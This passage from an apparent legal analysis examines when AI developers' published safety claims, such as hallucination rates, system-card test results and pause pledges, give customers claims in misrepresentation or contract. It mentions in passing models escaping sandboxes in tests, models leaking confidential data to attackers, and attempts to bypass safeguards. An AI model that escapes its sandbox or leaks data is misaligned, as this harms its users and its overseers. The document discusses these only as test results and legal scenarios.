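A developer that publishes a single score also suggests that it did not pick that score from several. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of scenarios on average, and the developer runs a test of 200 scenarios ten times. The runs will differ by chance, and the best of the ten will typically show a rate of about 3%. If the developer publishes that run without mentioning the other nine, every word may be accurate, but most readers would take 3% to be the typical result. They would have no reason to do so if the card described the figure as the best of ten.

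Finally, the customer may have bought a different model from the one the developer tested. Claim B is about Mythos, but most customers can buy only Fable. Fable has extra safeguards, so the difference probably favours the customer. It can instead disadvantage the customer when a developer tests a model before release and then changes it. Strictly, the score describes only the tested version, but a buyer who finds it in the released model's system card would reasonably assume that the developer knew of no change that made the model worse.

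### Two published claims about error rates

In 2023 and 2024, suppliers of AI tools for lawyers made strong claims about "hallucination", the tendency of language models to present false information as true. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's own content. Both companies' tools searched a legal database, then gave the language model the results along with the user's question.

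Magesh, Surani and colleagues (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024) put 202 legal questions to one LexisNexis tool, two Thomson Reuters tools and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that nobody could accuse them of picking ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned law that varies by place or had changed, 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts. Lawyers graded the answers by hand, and another grader who rechecked 48 answers agreed with the original grades 85% of the time. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims.

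By that definition, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and answered 65% of them accurately. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33%. Its Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4.

LexisNexis's claim may nevertheless have been literally true, because its links led to real documents. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided. Magesh and colleagues object that, on such a narrow reading, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question and still be "hallucination-free". The legal objection is similar, because the buyers were lawyers, who use citations to support a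 point, and a reasonable buyer would probably have expected the cited cases to be relevant. The same advertisement said LexisNexis's sources "can be relied upon with confidence", which makes the narrow reading harder to defend.

The 17% rate is of limited use to a claimant because the researchers wrote the questions partly to probe known weaknesses, and a supplier could fairly reply that its customers ask easier ones. But a customer could disprove an absolute claim such as "100%" with a few clear counterexamples, provided that they fall within what the claim covered.

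LexisNexis released a second generation of its product after the tests of April 2024. It wrote that "our promise is not perfection", but still promised hallucination-free linked citations. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, and granted it only after the researchers published their first results. The products have since changed and language models have improved greatly, so the 2024 error rates are a poor guide to the tools on sale today. But for a firm that signed in early 2024, the question would still be whether the claim was true then.

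Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafted summaries of patients' conditions for at least four large Texas hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found the company's figures "likely inaccurate" (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024).

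Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company also said the press release misrepresented the agreement, and it told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The two sides settled, so no court decided whether the rate was false.

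According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), the settlement applies for five years to any measurement of its AI's output that Pieces advertises. Pieces must either define the measurement and explain how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Both the definition and the method can change what such a number means. Pieces had announced that it had produced 5.4 million summaries. At a rate of one severe error per 100,000 summaries, these would contain about 54 severe errors. If the rate were instead one per 100,000 sentences, and each summary had 20 sentences, they would contain about 1,080.

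The method matters because very low error rates are hard to establish. To be 95% confident that errors occur less than once in 100,000 outputs, a tester who samples at random has to check about 300,000 outputs and find no errors (0.99999 multiplied by itself 300,000 times is about 0.05). If a hospital sued a supplier under the 1967 Act over a claimed rate this low, the supplier would have to show that it had tested about that many outputs or had another good reason to believe the figure.

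### "The risk is low"

Claim C, that the risk from misaligned models is low, is an opinion. The leading American decision on statements of opinion is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing homes, had told investors "we believe" that its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug makers. Pension funds that had bought its shares then sued under a section of the Securities Act of 1933 that makes companies liable for false or misleading statements in a share offering, even if they were not at fault.

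The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But a stated opinion is false if the speaker does not hold it, and it may also contain a factual claim. The Court imagined a chief executive who says she believes her company's televisions have the highest resolution "because we use a patented technology". If the company has no such technology, she has made a false statement of fact.

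An opinion can also mislead by omission if it implies something untrue about its basis. "We believe our conduct is lawful" implies some legal inquiry, so it could mislead investors if the company had never consulted a lawyer or had ignored its lawyers' advice. But a company need not disclose every doubt. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer did not, the company could leave out the junior lawyer's view. A reader would expect more checking behind a specific opinion, such as "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse", than behind a belief that there are enough to meet demand.

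Omnicare made its statements in a formal document for investors, who expect careful wording, so a launch announcement may imply less. But the U.S. Supreme Court said that much of the ordinary law of misrepresentation follows the same principles, especially when the speaker has special knowledge. It cited an English case, *Smith v Land and House Property Corp* (1884), in which the seller of a hotel had called its tenant "most desirable" although the tenant was behind with the rent. Lord Justice Bowen reasoned that when the person who knows the facts best gives an opinion, he implies that he knows facts that justify it. An English court later took a similar view of an expert's forecast in *Esso v Mardon*.

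A developer knows far more about its models than any customer does, so a reader of claim C could reasonably assume that Anthropic had investigated the risk and that its conclusion fairly reflected what it found. A serious incident next year would not prove the opinion false. A customer would have a much better case with evidence that Anthropic had skipped a test its argument depended on, or that most of its own evaluators had rejected the conclusion. Evidence that one researcher disagreed would probably not be enough.

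Anthropic's risk report also lists reasons why its conclusions might be wrong, and under *Omnicare* a court has to read an opinion together with its hedges. The report's narrower claims are easier to challenge than its overall conclusion. For example, if Anthropic writes that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, it implies that someone looked for them.

### Plans and practices

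A promise is about the future, so breaking one does not by itself mean that a developer misstated an existing fact. But a promise does misstate a fact if the speaker did not mean it when making it. In *Edgington*, the prospectus said that the company would spend the loan on its buildings and on expanding its trade, but the directors wanted the money to pay pressing debts. Bowen reasoned that the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", and held the directors liable.

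Claim E is a promise to pause development unless adequate safeguards are in place. A developer that meant this promise when it published it has made no misrepresentation, even if it drops the promise a year later under pressure from competitors. To show misrepresentation, a customer would need evidence from the time of publication that the developer did not mean it, such as board minutes in which the directors agreed never to pause. Without such evidence, the customer would have to argue that the promise was a term of the contract.

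Claim D, that OpenAI tests its experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight, describes a present practice. It is closer to EDS's "proper analysis" than to a promise, and OpenAI's records could prove it false even if OpenAI intended to be careful. The cyberattack that California alleges would not by itself prove the claim false, because strict controls sometimes fail. "Constant" is easier to disprove than "strict", since a log showing that nobody was watching for one night would be enough. To judge "strict", a court would probably need expert evidence on how strictly other laboratories control their tests.

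Proving that a claim induced a customer to enter a contract may be harder than proving that the claim was false. Few people subscribe to ChatGPT because of how OpenAI tests unreleased models. A company that lets OpenAI's agents work inside its own network could more plausibly say that such testing influenced its decision. If that company sued in England, OpenAI would have to show what grounds it had for the statement, and would struggle to do that if whoever wrote it had never asked the testing team.

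## When a safety claim becomes a term of the contract

A customer can rarely get damages for misrepresentation if the developer took care but was mistaken, or if it made a sincere promise and later changed its mind. In both cases, the customer needs the statement to be a term of the contract.

### How courts recognise a promise

English courts ask whether a reasonable person would have understood the speaker to be promising that the statement was true. The leading case is *Heilbut, Symons & Co v Buckleton* (1913). Heilbut, Symons, a firm of merchants, was selling shares in a new company. Buckleton bought a large number of them after telephoning one of the firm's managers, who confirmed that they were "bringing out a rubber company". The new company had far fewer rubber trees than expected, and the shares did badly. The House of Lords rejected Buckleton's argument that the firm had promised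 him a rubber company. Lord Moulton said the manager had only answered a request for information, and nothing showed an intention to guarantee the answer.

Lord Moulton was also protecting a rule of his time that an innocent misrepresentation gave no right to damages. If courts had treated statements as promises too easily, buyers could have avoided that rule by calling every false statement a broken promise. Parliament has since given buyers damages for careless misrepresentations, but courts still use the test of intention.

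Most published safety claims resemble the manager's answer, since they inform readers but guarantee nothing. A court needs some sign that the developer went further before it treats a claim as a promise. It may consider how soon the contract followed the statement (*Routledge v McKay*), which side knew more (*Oscar Chess v Williams* and *Dick Bentley v Harold Smith*), how important the statement was to the buyer, and whether the seller encouraged the buyer to check it.

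In *Bannerman v White* (1861), a merchant told a hop grower that he would not even ask the price of hops treated with sulphur. The grower said he had not used any, but he had used it on about five acres out of 300. The court held that the absence of sulphur was a term of the contract and that the merchant could refuse the hops. A hospital is in a similar position if it states in its invitation to bidders that it will reject any model without a certain safeguard, and then gets a written assurance from the developer. Like the merchant, it has told the seller how much the point matters. A customer who signs up on a website usually hasn't told the developer what it considers important.

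Two other cases concern the buyer's own inspection. In *Ecay v Godfrey* (1947), the seller of a boat said it was sound but advised the buyer to have it surveyed. The court held that this statement was not a promise, since a seller who guarantees something does not normally suggest an inspection. In *Schawel v Reade* (1913), a buyer was examining a horse he wanted for breeding when the seller told him he need not look for anything, because the horse was perfectly sound. The buyer stopped looking, and the House of Lords held that there was evidence of a promise.

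Developers' standard terms are closer to *Ecay*, because OpenAI and Anthropic both make business customers responsible for evaluating whether the model's answers suit their purposes. But a customer can check answers far more easily than a system card. It cannot, for example, repeat a test that the developer ran on an unreleased version with the safeguards removed, so a court might give less weight to a general instruction to check when a claim rests on such a test. A salesperson who tells a bank not to bother with its own security tests, because the developer has already done them, is behaving like the seller in *Schawel*.

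### Does "documentation" include a system card?

A customer does not have to argue about intention if the written contract contains the promise. Some software suppliers promise in the contract that their product will match its documentation. If the documentation includes the system card, a customer may be able to enforce parts of the card.

In its Services Agreement of May 2025, OpenAI warrants to business customers that its services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation", which it defines as the documentation that it "provides to Customer or otherwise makes publicly available". OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms* and the version for US government customers that the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, approved in April 2026 contain almost the same warranty. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists a newer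 standard agreement that took effect on 1 January 2026, so a customer should check the wording it accepted.

Read literally, the definition of "Documentation" in OpenAI's agreement covers system cards, because OpenAI publishes them and they are about the model. Courts also tend to read unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them. OpenAI could reply that "documentation" in a software contract normally means manuals and technical specifications. The agreement uses the word in roughly that sense elsewhere, when it refers to limits on usage "described in the applicable Order Form or Documentation".

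OpenAI could have removed the doubt by defining Documentation more narrowly. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, defines it in its business agreement as the technical documentation for its services at one web address, so a model card published elsewhere would probably fall outside it. A customer's lawyer could contrast this with OpenAI's broader wording, which seems to favor the customer. But a judge might still doubt that OpenAI meant to guarantee a long research document through a routine software clause.

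Even if the system card is Documentation, OpenAI promises only that the services will conform to it, not that every sentence in it is true. Suppose a card states that a model refused 98% of harmful requests in a certain test. If the model that customers use refuses only 80% in the same test, the service probably does not conform. But suppose the card states that outside experts tested the model for six weeks, when they spent two. That sentence is false, but the warranty would not cover it because it does not describe the service. The warranty would not cover Claim D either, because that claim is about how strictly OpenAI controls its own testing.

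The warranty applies only when the customer uses the services "in accordance with this Agreement". Customers must not bypass OpenAI's safety measures or permit their users to do so. This could matter a great deal because many safety tests measure how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards. If a model fails under such an attack, OpenAI could argue that the use broke the agreement, so the warranty never applied. The customer would answer that it had not permitted the attack. OpenAI also excludes beta services, which it defines to include anything labelled "preview" or "early access".

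The warranty covers the customer for longer than a claim for misrepresentation would. A representation has to be true only up to the time of the contract, whereas OpenAI promises that its services will conform to the Documentation throughout the contract. But OpenAI may be able to revise the Documentation. The agreement has a rule for which version of OpenAI's policies applies to each customer, but none for the Documentation. A customer that wants to rely on a particular system card would do better to attach it to the order form and state there that the model will conform to it, since the order form takes priority if the contract documents conflict.

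Anthropic makes no comparable promise. In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, it warrants only that it has authority to make the contract and that doing so will not break its own corporate rules. It supplies its services, including documentation, "as is". The documents it names as part of the contract include its usage policy and price list, but no system card, risk report or safety framework. An ordinary business customer therefore cannot use a documentation warranty to enforce claim B or C, both of which concern Anthropic's models.

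A customer might also be able to rely on Anthropic's promise to comply with all laws that apply to its provision of the services. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. A customer could argue that such a statement also breaches the contract. Anthropic would presumably answer that SB 53 regulates what it tells the public, not how it provides the service, and the customer's argument seems unlikely to succeed.

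Google's promise about documentation probably does not cover its hosted models. In terms dating from June 2021, Google Cloud (2021) warranted that its "Premium Software" would perform in line with the documentation for one year after delivery. But Google Cloud's list of services states that Premium Software is not a service under the main agreement. Businesses that use Gemini models directly through Google's programming interface accept other contracts, the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) and Google's general terms for such interfaces, so a customer has to work out which contract applies before looking for a warranty.

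English law may not govern a British business's contract with a developer. OpenAI and Anthropic both choose Irish law for business customers in the United Kingdom, the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and Californian law for most others. Applying Irish rather than English law probably makes little difference to the test of intention, since Irish courts draw on many of the same cases, and *Schawel v Reade* was itself an appeal from Ireland.

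### A second contract with the developer

Many businesses get a model through another company, such as a cloud provider or a software supplier. Their contract is with that supplier, so under the rule of privity they generally cannot sue the developer on it. But a court may find a collateral contract, in which the developer promised that a statement was true in return for the business buying from the supplier.

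In *Shanklin Pier v Detel Products* (1951), the owners of a pier on the Isle of Wight had hired contractors to repaint it. A representative of Detel, a paint manufacturer, told the owners that its paint would last seven to ten years. The owners told the contractors to buy the paint, but it lasted only about three months. The contractors had bought the paint, so the owners had no contract of sale with Detel. The judge nevertheless held that Detel had promised the owners that the paint would last, and that in return the owners had told the contractors to buy it.

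A hospital could be in a similar position if a developer assured it that a model would not reveal patient records and, because of that assurance, the hospital told its software supplier to use the model. The hospital would have given the developer a sale in return for the assurance.

A claim based on published literature is much harder to establish. In *Lambert v Lewis* (1982), a badly designed coupling let a trailer come loose from a farmer's Land Rover, and the trailer killed two people. The dealers who had sold the coupling tried to pass their liability on to the manufacturer, which had described it as foolproof in its sales literature. The Court of Appeal held that the manufacturer had not intended these statements as a contractual promise to the dealers. The House of Lords later decided the case on another ground and left this point open.

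A system card is much closer to the manufacturer's claims in *Lambert*, which were written for the whole market, than to what Detel's representative told one buyer about one pier. This is a serious obstacle to a contract claim against the developer by anyone who buys a model through a reseller after reading the card, although the card may be far more precise than the word "foolproof".

A statement to the whole public can be a promise. ABTA, the British travel agents' association, required its members to display a notice stating that ABTA "arranges for you to be reimbursed" if a tour operator fails before the holiday begins. In *Bowerman v ABTA* (1996), a tour operator failed before a school skiing trip, and ABTA refused to refund the part of the price that had paid for insurance. The Court of Appeal held, by two judges to one, that the notice was an offer which customers accepted by booking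 with an ABTA member.

The notice described a definite benefit for a definite group of people, and ABTA displayed it to make them confident enough to book. A developer would make a similar promise if it published an offer to compensate any customer whose data leaked through its model. Few safety claims offer anything so definite. One of the three judges thought even ABTA's notice was not a promise, so a developer's more general statement about its safeguards would be a weak basis for a contract claim.

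### Statements to consumers in the United Kingdom

Under section 50 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, when a business supplies a service to a consumer, anything it says or writes to the consumer about itself or the service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to enter the contract or when making a later decision about the service. The consumer does not have to prove that the business intended a promise.

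Section 50 could make a real difference to claim F, that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. Suppose a British parent pays for a subscription after reading OpenAI's advertisement about "always-on teen safety protections". The parent could argue that the contract now includes a term that these protections exist and are always on. If the protections failed for a week, OpenAI would then be in breach even if it had taken reasonable care. The parent could enforce a promise that the product is safe only if they had seen wording that promised this. They would also have to accept any qualification OpenAI gave on the same occasion, such as a warning that the filters miss some harmful material.

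The consumer must have taken the statement into account, and few people have probably done that with a system card. The statement must also come from the business that supplies the service, or from someone acting for it, so it may matter which OpenAI company published it. There is also some doubt about whether a chatbot subscription is a service, because a chatbot has features of both a service and "digital content". The Act has separate rules for digital content, which must match its description.

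The remedies may be modest. The consumer can ask the business to perform the service again or reduce the price, and part of a monthly subscription is not much money. The consumer can also claim damages, which would matter more if the failure had caused a serious injury. Businesses cannot use section 50, so it does not help the companies most likely to have read a system card before buying.

### Express warranties in the United States

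American law makes it easier to turn a factual statement into a promise, at least in a sale of goods. Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that the states have largely adopted, a seller creates an express warranty by making a factual statement or promise about the goods that becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller does not have to use the word "warrant" or intend to guarantee anything, whereas the claim in *Heilbut* failed for lack of that intention. A seller's opinion or praise of the goods still does not create a warranty.

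The phrase "basis of the bargain" also relaxes the reliance requirement. Fortnow and Kim explain in *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services* that the buyer need not show any particular reliance, because the code treats the seller's factual statements as part of the description of the goods. Advertisements can create a warranty in this way.

Courts disagree about how much of the old reliance requirement survives. In the Golfing Gizmo case, the Supreme Court of California noted that the law might let a seller escape liability by proving that the buyer did not rely on the statement, or might make reliance irrelevant. It did not have to decide which. Some courts also require the buyer to have known about the statement. In those courts, a company that first opened the system card after something went wrong would have trouble enforcing its claims.

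The harder problem is that this part of the UCC covers goods, and most customers never receive a copy of the model. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court held that software could be goods. It compared software to a professor's lecture, which is not goods when delivered but becomes goods when printed in a book. A model that runs on the developer's computers and answers questions over the internet seems closer to the live lecture. A model that customers download is closer to the book, but its developer may license it for free, and then there may be no sale.

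Fortnow and Kim argue that tangibility makes little sense as a legal test now that so many products depend on software and online features. Their argument concerns product liability, the law on defective products, but it applies to warranties too. A company that relies on a factual claim about software is no less exposed when the software runs on someone else's computer. However, applying the UCC would also bring in its other rules for sales, including implied warranties of quality, and some of these rules fit a constantly changing online service badly.

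Fortnow and Kim note that a court can look to the UCC for guidance even when the contract is for a service, so a customer of a hosted model still has an argument under it. If that argument fails, the customer has to prove an ordinary contractual promise. The buyer's case is much simpler when a manufacturer builds the model into a physical product, such as a toy or a car. The buyer can then treat a factual safety claim on the box much as the court treated the words on the Golfing Gizmo's carton.

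### Customers and regulators who negotiated

Developers sometimes make binding safety commitments because a regulator or a large customer asks for them. A charity controlled OpenAI's business, and in 2025 the company needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could restructure. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions ensuring that OpenAI will use charitable assets for their intended purpose, that "safety will be prioritized" and that the company will stay in California.

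On its own, "safety will be prioritized" is hardly more precise than claim A, that safety is "core to our mission". But OpenAI also signed a memorandum of understanding with Bonta's office, under which a safety committee of the nonprofit parent can halt a model's release. A court could determine whether this committee exists and has that power. Because OpenAI made these commitments to the attorney general, he is the obvious party to enforce them, and a ChatGPT subscriber would probably have no contractual right to do so.

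In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, which sets rules for federal agencies buying large language models. Agencies must include contract terms that require the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and must obtain certain information from the supplier, including a model card, system card or data card. The memorandum is not mainly about dangerous capabilities, so it does not make a developer's whole safety case a contractual promise.

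It may still make a system card easier to enforce. The government version of OpenAI's agreement defines Documentation to include whatever documentation OpenAI "provides to Customer". If OpenAI gives an agency a system card because the agency has to obtain one before buying, OpenAI can hardly say that the card was only a research publication for specialists. The agency would also have shown that the card mattered to it, as the merchant in *Bannerman* did with sulphur.

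Other large customers can negotiate their own wording. In its contract with California State University, OpenAI (2026) agreed to use "industry standard qualified personnel" to perform its services, a promise missing from its standard agreement of May 2025. This suggests that a customer of this size could also ask for a clause on model safety, although this one covers only staffing. A small business that accepts the terms online cannot negotiate them.

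### Claims B and E as terms

Claim B is that, in tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 does less than earlier models to break out of its sandbox. If a customer simply accepts Anthropic's standard terms, this claim is probably not a term of their contract. Anthropic published the result for everyone, does not warrant that its services match their documentation, and has no reason to know that the result mattered to this customer.

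Mythos is available only to approved organisations, which may well discuss the model with Anthropic before they get access. Suppose a bank writes that it will connect Mythos to its network only if the published sandbox results are correct, and Anthropic confirms in writing that they are. The bank then has a good argument under *Bannerman* that Anthropic promised the results were correct. If an engineer had mislabelled them, Anthropic would be liable however carefully it had checked them.

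The bank would still have to show what Anthropic had promised. A confirmation that the test results are correct is a promise about the tests, and a court would probably not read it as a promise that Mythos will behave equally well on the bank's own network. If the bank wants that promise, it should ask for it separately, though Anthropic might refuse because it does not control how the bank sets up its systems. Damages for a wrong test result could also be small if the true result was only slightly worse than the published one.

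Claim E, "We will pause development unless adequate safeguards are in place", is worded as a promise, unlike claim B. But a developer that puts it in a safety framework is usually describing its policy to the world, and may reserve the right to change that policy. Unlike ABTA's notice, the claim offers customers no particular benefit in return for buying. The word "adequate" would not necessarily make the claim too vague to enforce, since a court could hear experts on what counts as adequate, as Lord Justice Lindley was willing to do in *Carlill*. But if the framework lets the developer decide what is adequate, a court would be reluctant to substitute its own view.

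A customer who got past these problems would have trouble proving a loss. If the developer had paused as promised, the customer would not have had the new model, and it may well be better off having the model. If the new model damaged the customer's business, the customer would have a real loss, but would have to show that a pause would have prevented it. A court order to stop development would match the promise better, but courts have discretion over such orders and might well refuse one to a single customer.

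A regulator is better placed than a customer to hold a developer to claim E, because a regulator does not need to have lost money. A business customer would do better to negotiate a narrower promise. For example, the developer could agree not to move the customer's account to a new model until that model has passed a named test, and to let the customer leave without charge if it breaks that promise.

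## The timing test: how close the claim was to the contract

When English courts decide whether a statement is a contractual term, they treat the time between the statement and the contract as evidence of what the parties intended. A statement made minutes before a deal probably helped to settle it. If weeks pass and the parties then sign a document that omits the statement, a reasonable observer would suppose that they did not mean it to be binding.

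In *Routledge v McKay* (1954), the seller of a motorcycle told the buyer, relying on its registration book, that it was a 1942 model. The motorcycle was several years older, but a previous owner had modified it and registered it under the wrong date. The two men signed a written agreement about a week later that did not mention the year. The Court of Appeal held that the date was not a term of the contract, partly because of the delay.

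Mr Justice Lightman set out the modern approach in *Inntrepreneur Pub Co v East Crown Ltd* (2000). A pub tenant had agreed in August 1996 to take a 30-year lease that obliged it to buy beer from the landlord's chosen supplier. The tenant later stopped buying the beer and argued that the landlord had promised, before the lease, to end this obligation in March 1998. Lightman said that the longer the interval between a statement and the contract, the stronger the presumption that the parties did not intend the statement to bind them. He also thought a promise was harder to infer if the parties later signed a written contract with no matching term, and easier to infer from a statement of existing fact than from a forecast. The tenant lost because the agreement contained an entire agreement clause, which says that the written contract is the whole bargain.

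A short gap is not enough by itself. In *Papanicola v Sandhu*, a man who had guaranteed payments for a business said the seller's side had promised him a £120,000 discount four days before he signed. The judge, Picken (2011), did not believe him, partly because he had left the discount out of an earlier sworn statement about the debt. Picken added that the contract's entire agreement clause would have defeated the promise anyway.

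### Why the date matters less in the United States

In American sales law, by contrast, the precise time of a seller's statement "is not material" if the statement is fairly part of the contract, according to the official commentary on section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code. A seller can even create a warranty after the sale. If a buyer asks for an extra assurance when collecting the goods and the seller gives it, the assurance changes the contract even if the buyer pays nothing more.

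English courts generally do not enforce an assurance given after the contract was made. In *Roscorla v Thomas* (1842), a man who had already sold a horse promised the buyer that it was sound, and the court held that the promise did not bind him because the buyer had given nothing new in return.

American law also gives intention less weight than English law does in contracts other than sales. Klass (2009) notes that English law requires an intention to be legally bound, while under the Restatement, an influential American summary of contract law, no such intention is necessary, though American practice is more complicated. A delay between the claim and the contract is useful mainly as evidence of the seller's intention, so it counts for less where that intention matters less. But the code's rule on timing helps with a model used over the internet only if a court is willing to apply the rule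 beyond goods.

### Representations continue until the contract

A delay does not weaken a representation in the same way. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor selling his practice said, truthfully, that it brought in £2,000 a year. He then fell ill, many patients left, and the practice was almost worthless by the time the sale was completed. The Court of Appeal held that he should have told the buyers. Lord Wright said that a statement made to induce a contract "is to be treated as a continuing representation". The speaker therefore has to correct it if it becomes untrue before the other side signs.

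Lord Justice Romer put the rule more narrowly, as the Cambridge Law Journal article *Pre-contractual Misrepresentation and the Limits of the Principle in With v O'Flanagan* points out, by requiring the speaker to know that the statement has become untrue. This could matter to a developer whose safeguards fail against a new method of attack it has not yet discovered. In practice the difference may be small, because a developer with no reason to suspect the problem would probably have reasonable grounds for its belief and so would not owe damages as of right under the Misrepresentation Act 1967.

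It can be hard to tell whether a safety claim has become untrue. An accurate report of a January test is still true in December, even if the product no longer performs that well. A customer would have to argue that the report had become a half-truth about the model now on sale. Developers can weaken that argument by dating their claims, as Anthropic does when it describes its risk reports as covering its models "at the time of publication".

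A newer document can also change how a customer would read an older one without contradicting it. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic says that the model has not met the company's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day later, in a filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. A customer who signed a contract on 11 November could hardly call the card false, but might reasonably say that it was incomplete.

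### Why system cards strain the test

Courts developed the timing test for conversations between two people. Lightman said that entire agreement clauses save the parties from searching their negotiations for a chance remark, "often long forgotten or difficult to recall or explain". Concern about such remarks also helps explain why courts distrust old statements in general, but it hardly applies to a system card, which is written and dated and stays on the developer's website.

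It is also unclear whether the gap should run from when the developer publishes the claim or from when the customer reads it. A developer publishes a model card once, and customers read it for months. If the gap runs from publication, a claim is less likely to be a term for a customer who signs in June than for one who signs in January, even if each read it on the morning they signed. If it runs from reading, the customer controls its length and the developer does not know it, which fits badly with a test of what both sides appeared to intend. For a public document, a court would probably do better to give the gap little weight and ask instead why the written contract left the claim out.

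Subscriptions create more than one possible contract date. A customer may sign up in March, renew every month and click to accept revised terms in August. If each step makes a new contract, the card is older each time and looks less like a term. But the developer also has to correct any representation that is no longer true before each new contract is made.

### From January to July

In an invented case under English law, a developer publishes a system card in January stating that, in a test, attackers extracted confidential data from its model in 0.5% of attempts. An accounting firm reads the card and in March takes out a three-month subscription. In May the developer puts a new model behind the same product name. The new model leaks data in 4% of attempts in the same test, but the developer leaves the January card on the product's web page. The firm renews in June, and in July an attacker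 obtains its clients' records after 100 attempts.

In January the claim is a statement of fact, and too specific to be puffery. It has no contractual consequences yet because nobody has relied on it.

By March the claim is a representation to the firm. If the developer had discovered in February that the test was faulty, it would have had to tell the firm before the firm signed. The claim is probably not a term, since two months have passed and the written contract does not repeat it. The firm's position would be much better if a sales manager had emailed the 0.5% figure on the morning of signing, in answer to a question about client records, because the statement would be only a few hours old and the developer would know that it mattered.

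The May update does not make the March representation false, because the claim was true when the firm signed. The developer also does not seem to have a general duty to tell existing customers that an old statement is no longer true. The nearest authority is about negligent professional advice. *Negligent professional advice a once only breach* (2016), by the barristers' chambers 3PB, explains a Court of Appeal decision that a professional does not continue to breach a contract merely by failing to correct bad advice, unless the contract creates a continuing duty.

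If the 0.5% figure was a term, whether the developer was in breach in May depends on what it promised. It has not broken a promise that the January result was accurate, but it has broken a promise that the service would keep performing at that level, unless the contract lets it change the service. A warranty like OpenAI's, that the service will conform to its documentation, would be closer to a promise about continuing performance if the card counts as documentation.

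The firm has its best chance of a claim if it signs a new order in June, because that order is a new contract and the January card is still on the product page. The firm can argue that the card described the product it was renewing and was by then wrong by a factor of eight. The developer had tested the new model, so it could not show reasonable grounds for believing the old figure. If someone deliberately left the card up to keep customers, the firm may be able to prove fraud.

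The developer has a better answer if the subscription runs until the customer cancels. It will argue that the only contract was made in March, when the claim was true. English insurance law treats an annual renewal as a new contract, for which the customer must disclose material facts again, but insurance has special rules. A monthly charge to a credit card, with nobody reading or signing anything, looks much more like the old contract continuing.

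If the developer had instead published a new card in May with the 4% figure, it is uncertain whether that would have corrected the old claim for a firm that never saw the new card. In *Peekay v ANZ* (2006), a bank employee misdescribed an investment. A few days later the customer signed documents that described it correctly, but did not read them, and lost the case. A developer that put the new figure in the renewal form would be in much the same position as the bank. A developer that only added a new file to its website would have a weaker defence.

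After the theft in July, the firm has to show that the false claim caused its loss. For misrepresentation, it would argue that, had it known the true leak rate, it would have stopped using the service in June, before the theft. For breach of a term, it would have to compare the theft with what would have happened at the promised leak rate. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 98% at the actual rate of 4% (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) and about 39% at the promised rate of 0.5% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). The promised model would therefore probably have kept the records safe, which is enough in a civil case.

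A British consumer could find it easier than the firm to rely on the January claim, because section 50 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 also covers decisions made after signing up, such as whether to stay. If the claim became a term this way, changing it would need the consumer's express agreement, so posting a new card on a website would not be enough.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Claim E, the promise to pause development unless adequate safeguards are in place, closely resembles a real one. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force from May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed a higher security standard, and Anthropic had not yet met that standard, it promised that "we will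 pause training until we have implemented" that standard.

The same document contained two important qualifications. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. In a footnote, Anthropic warned that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

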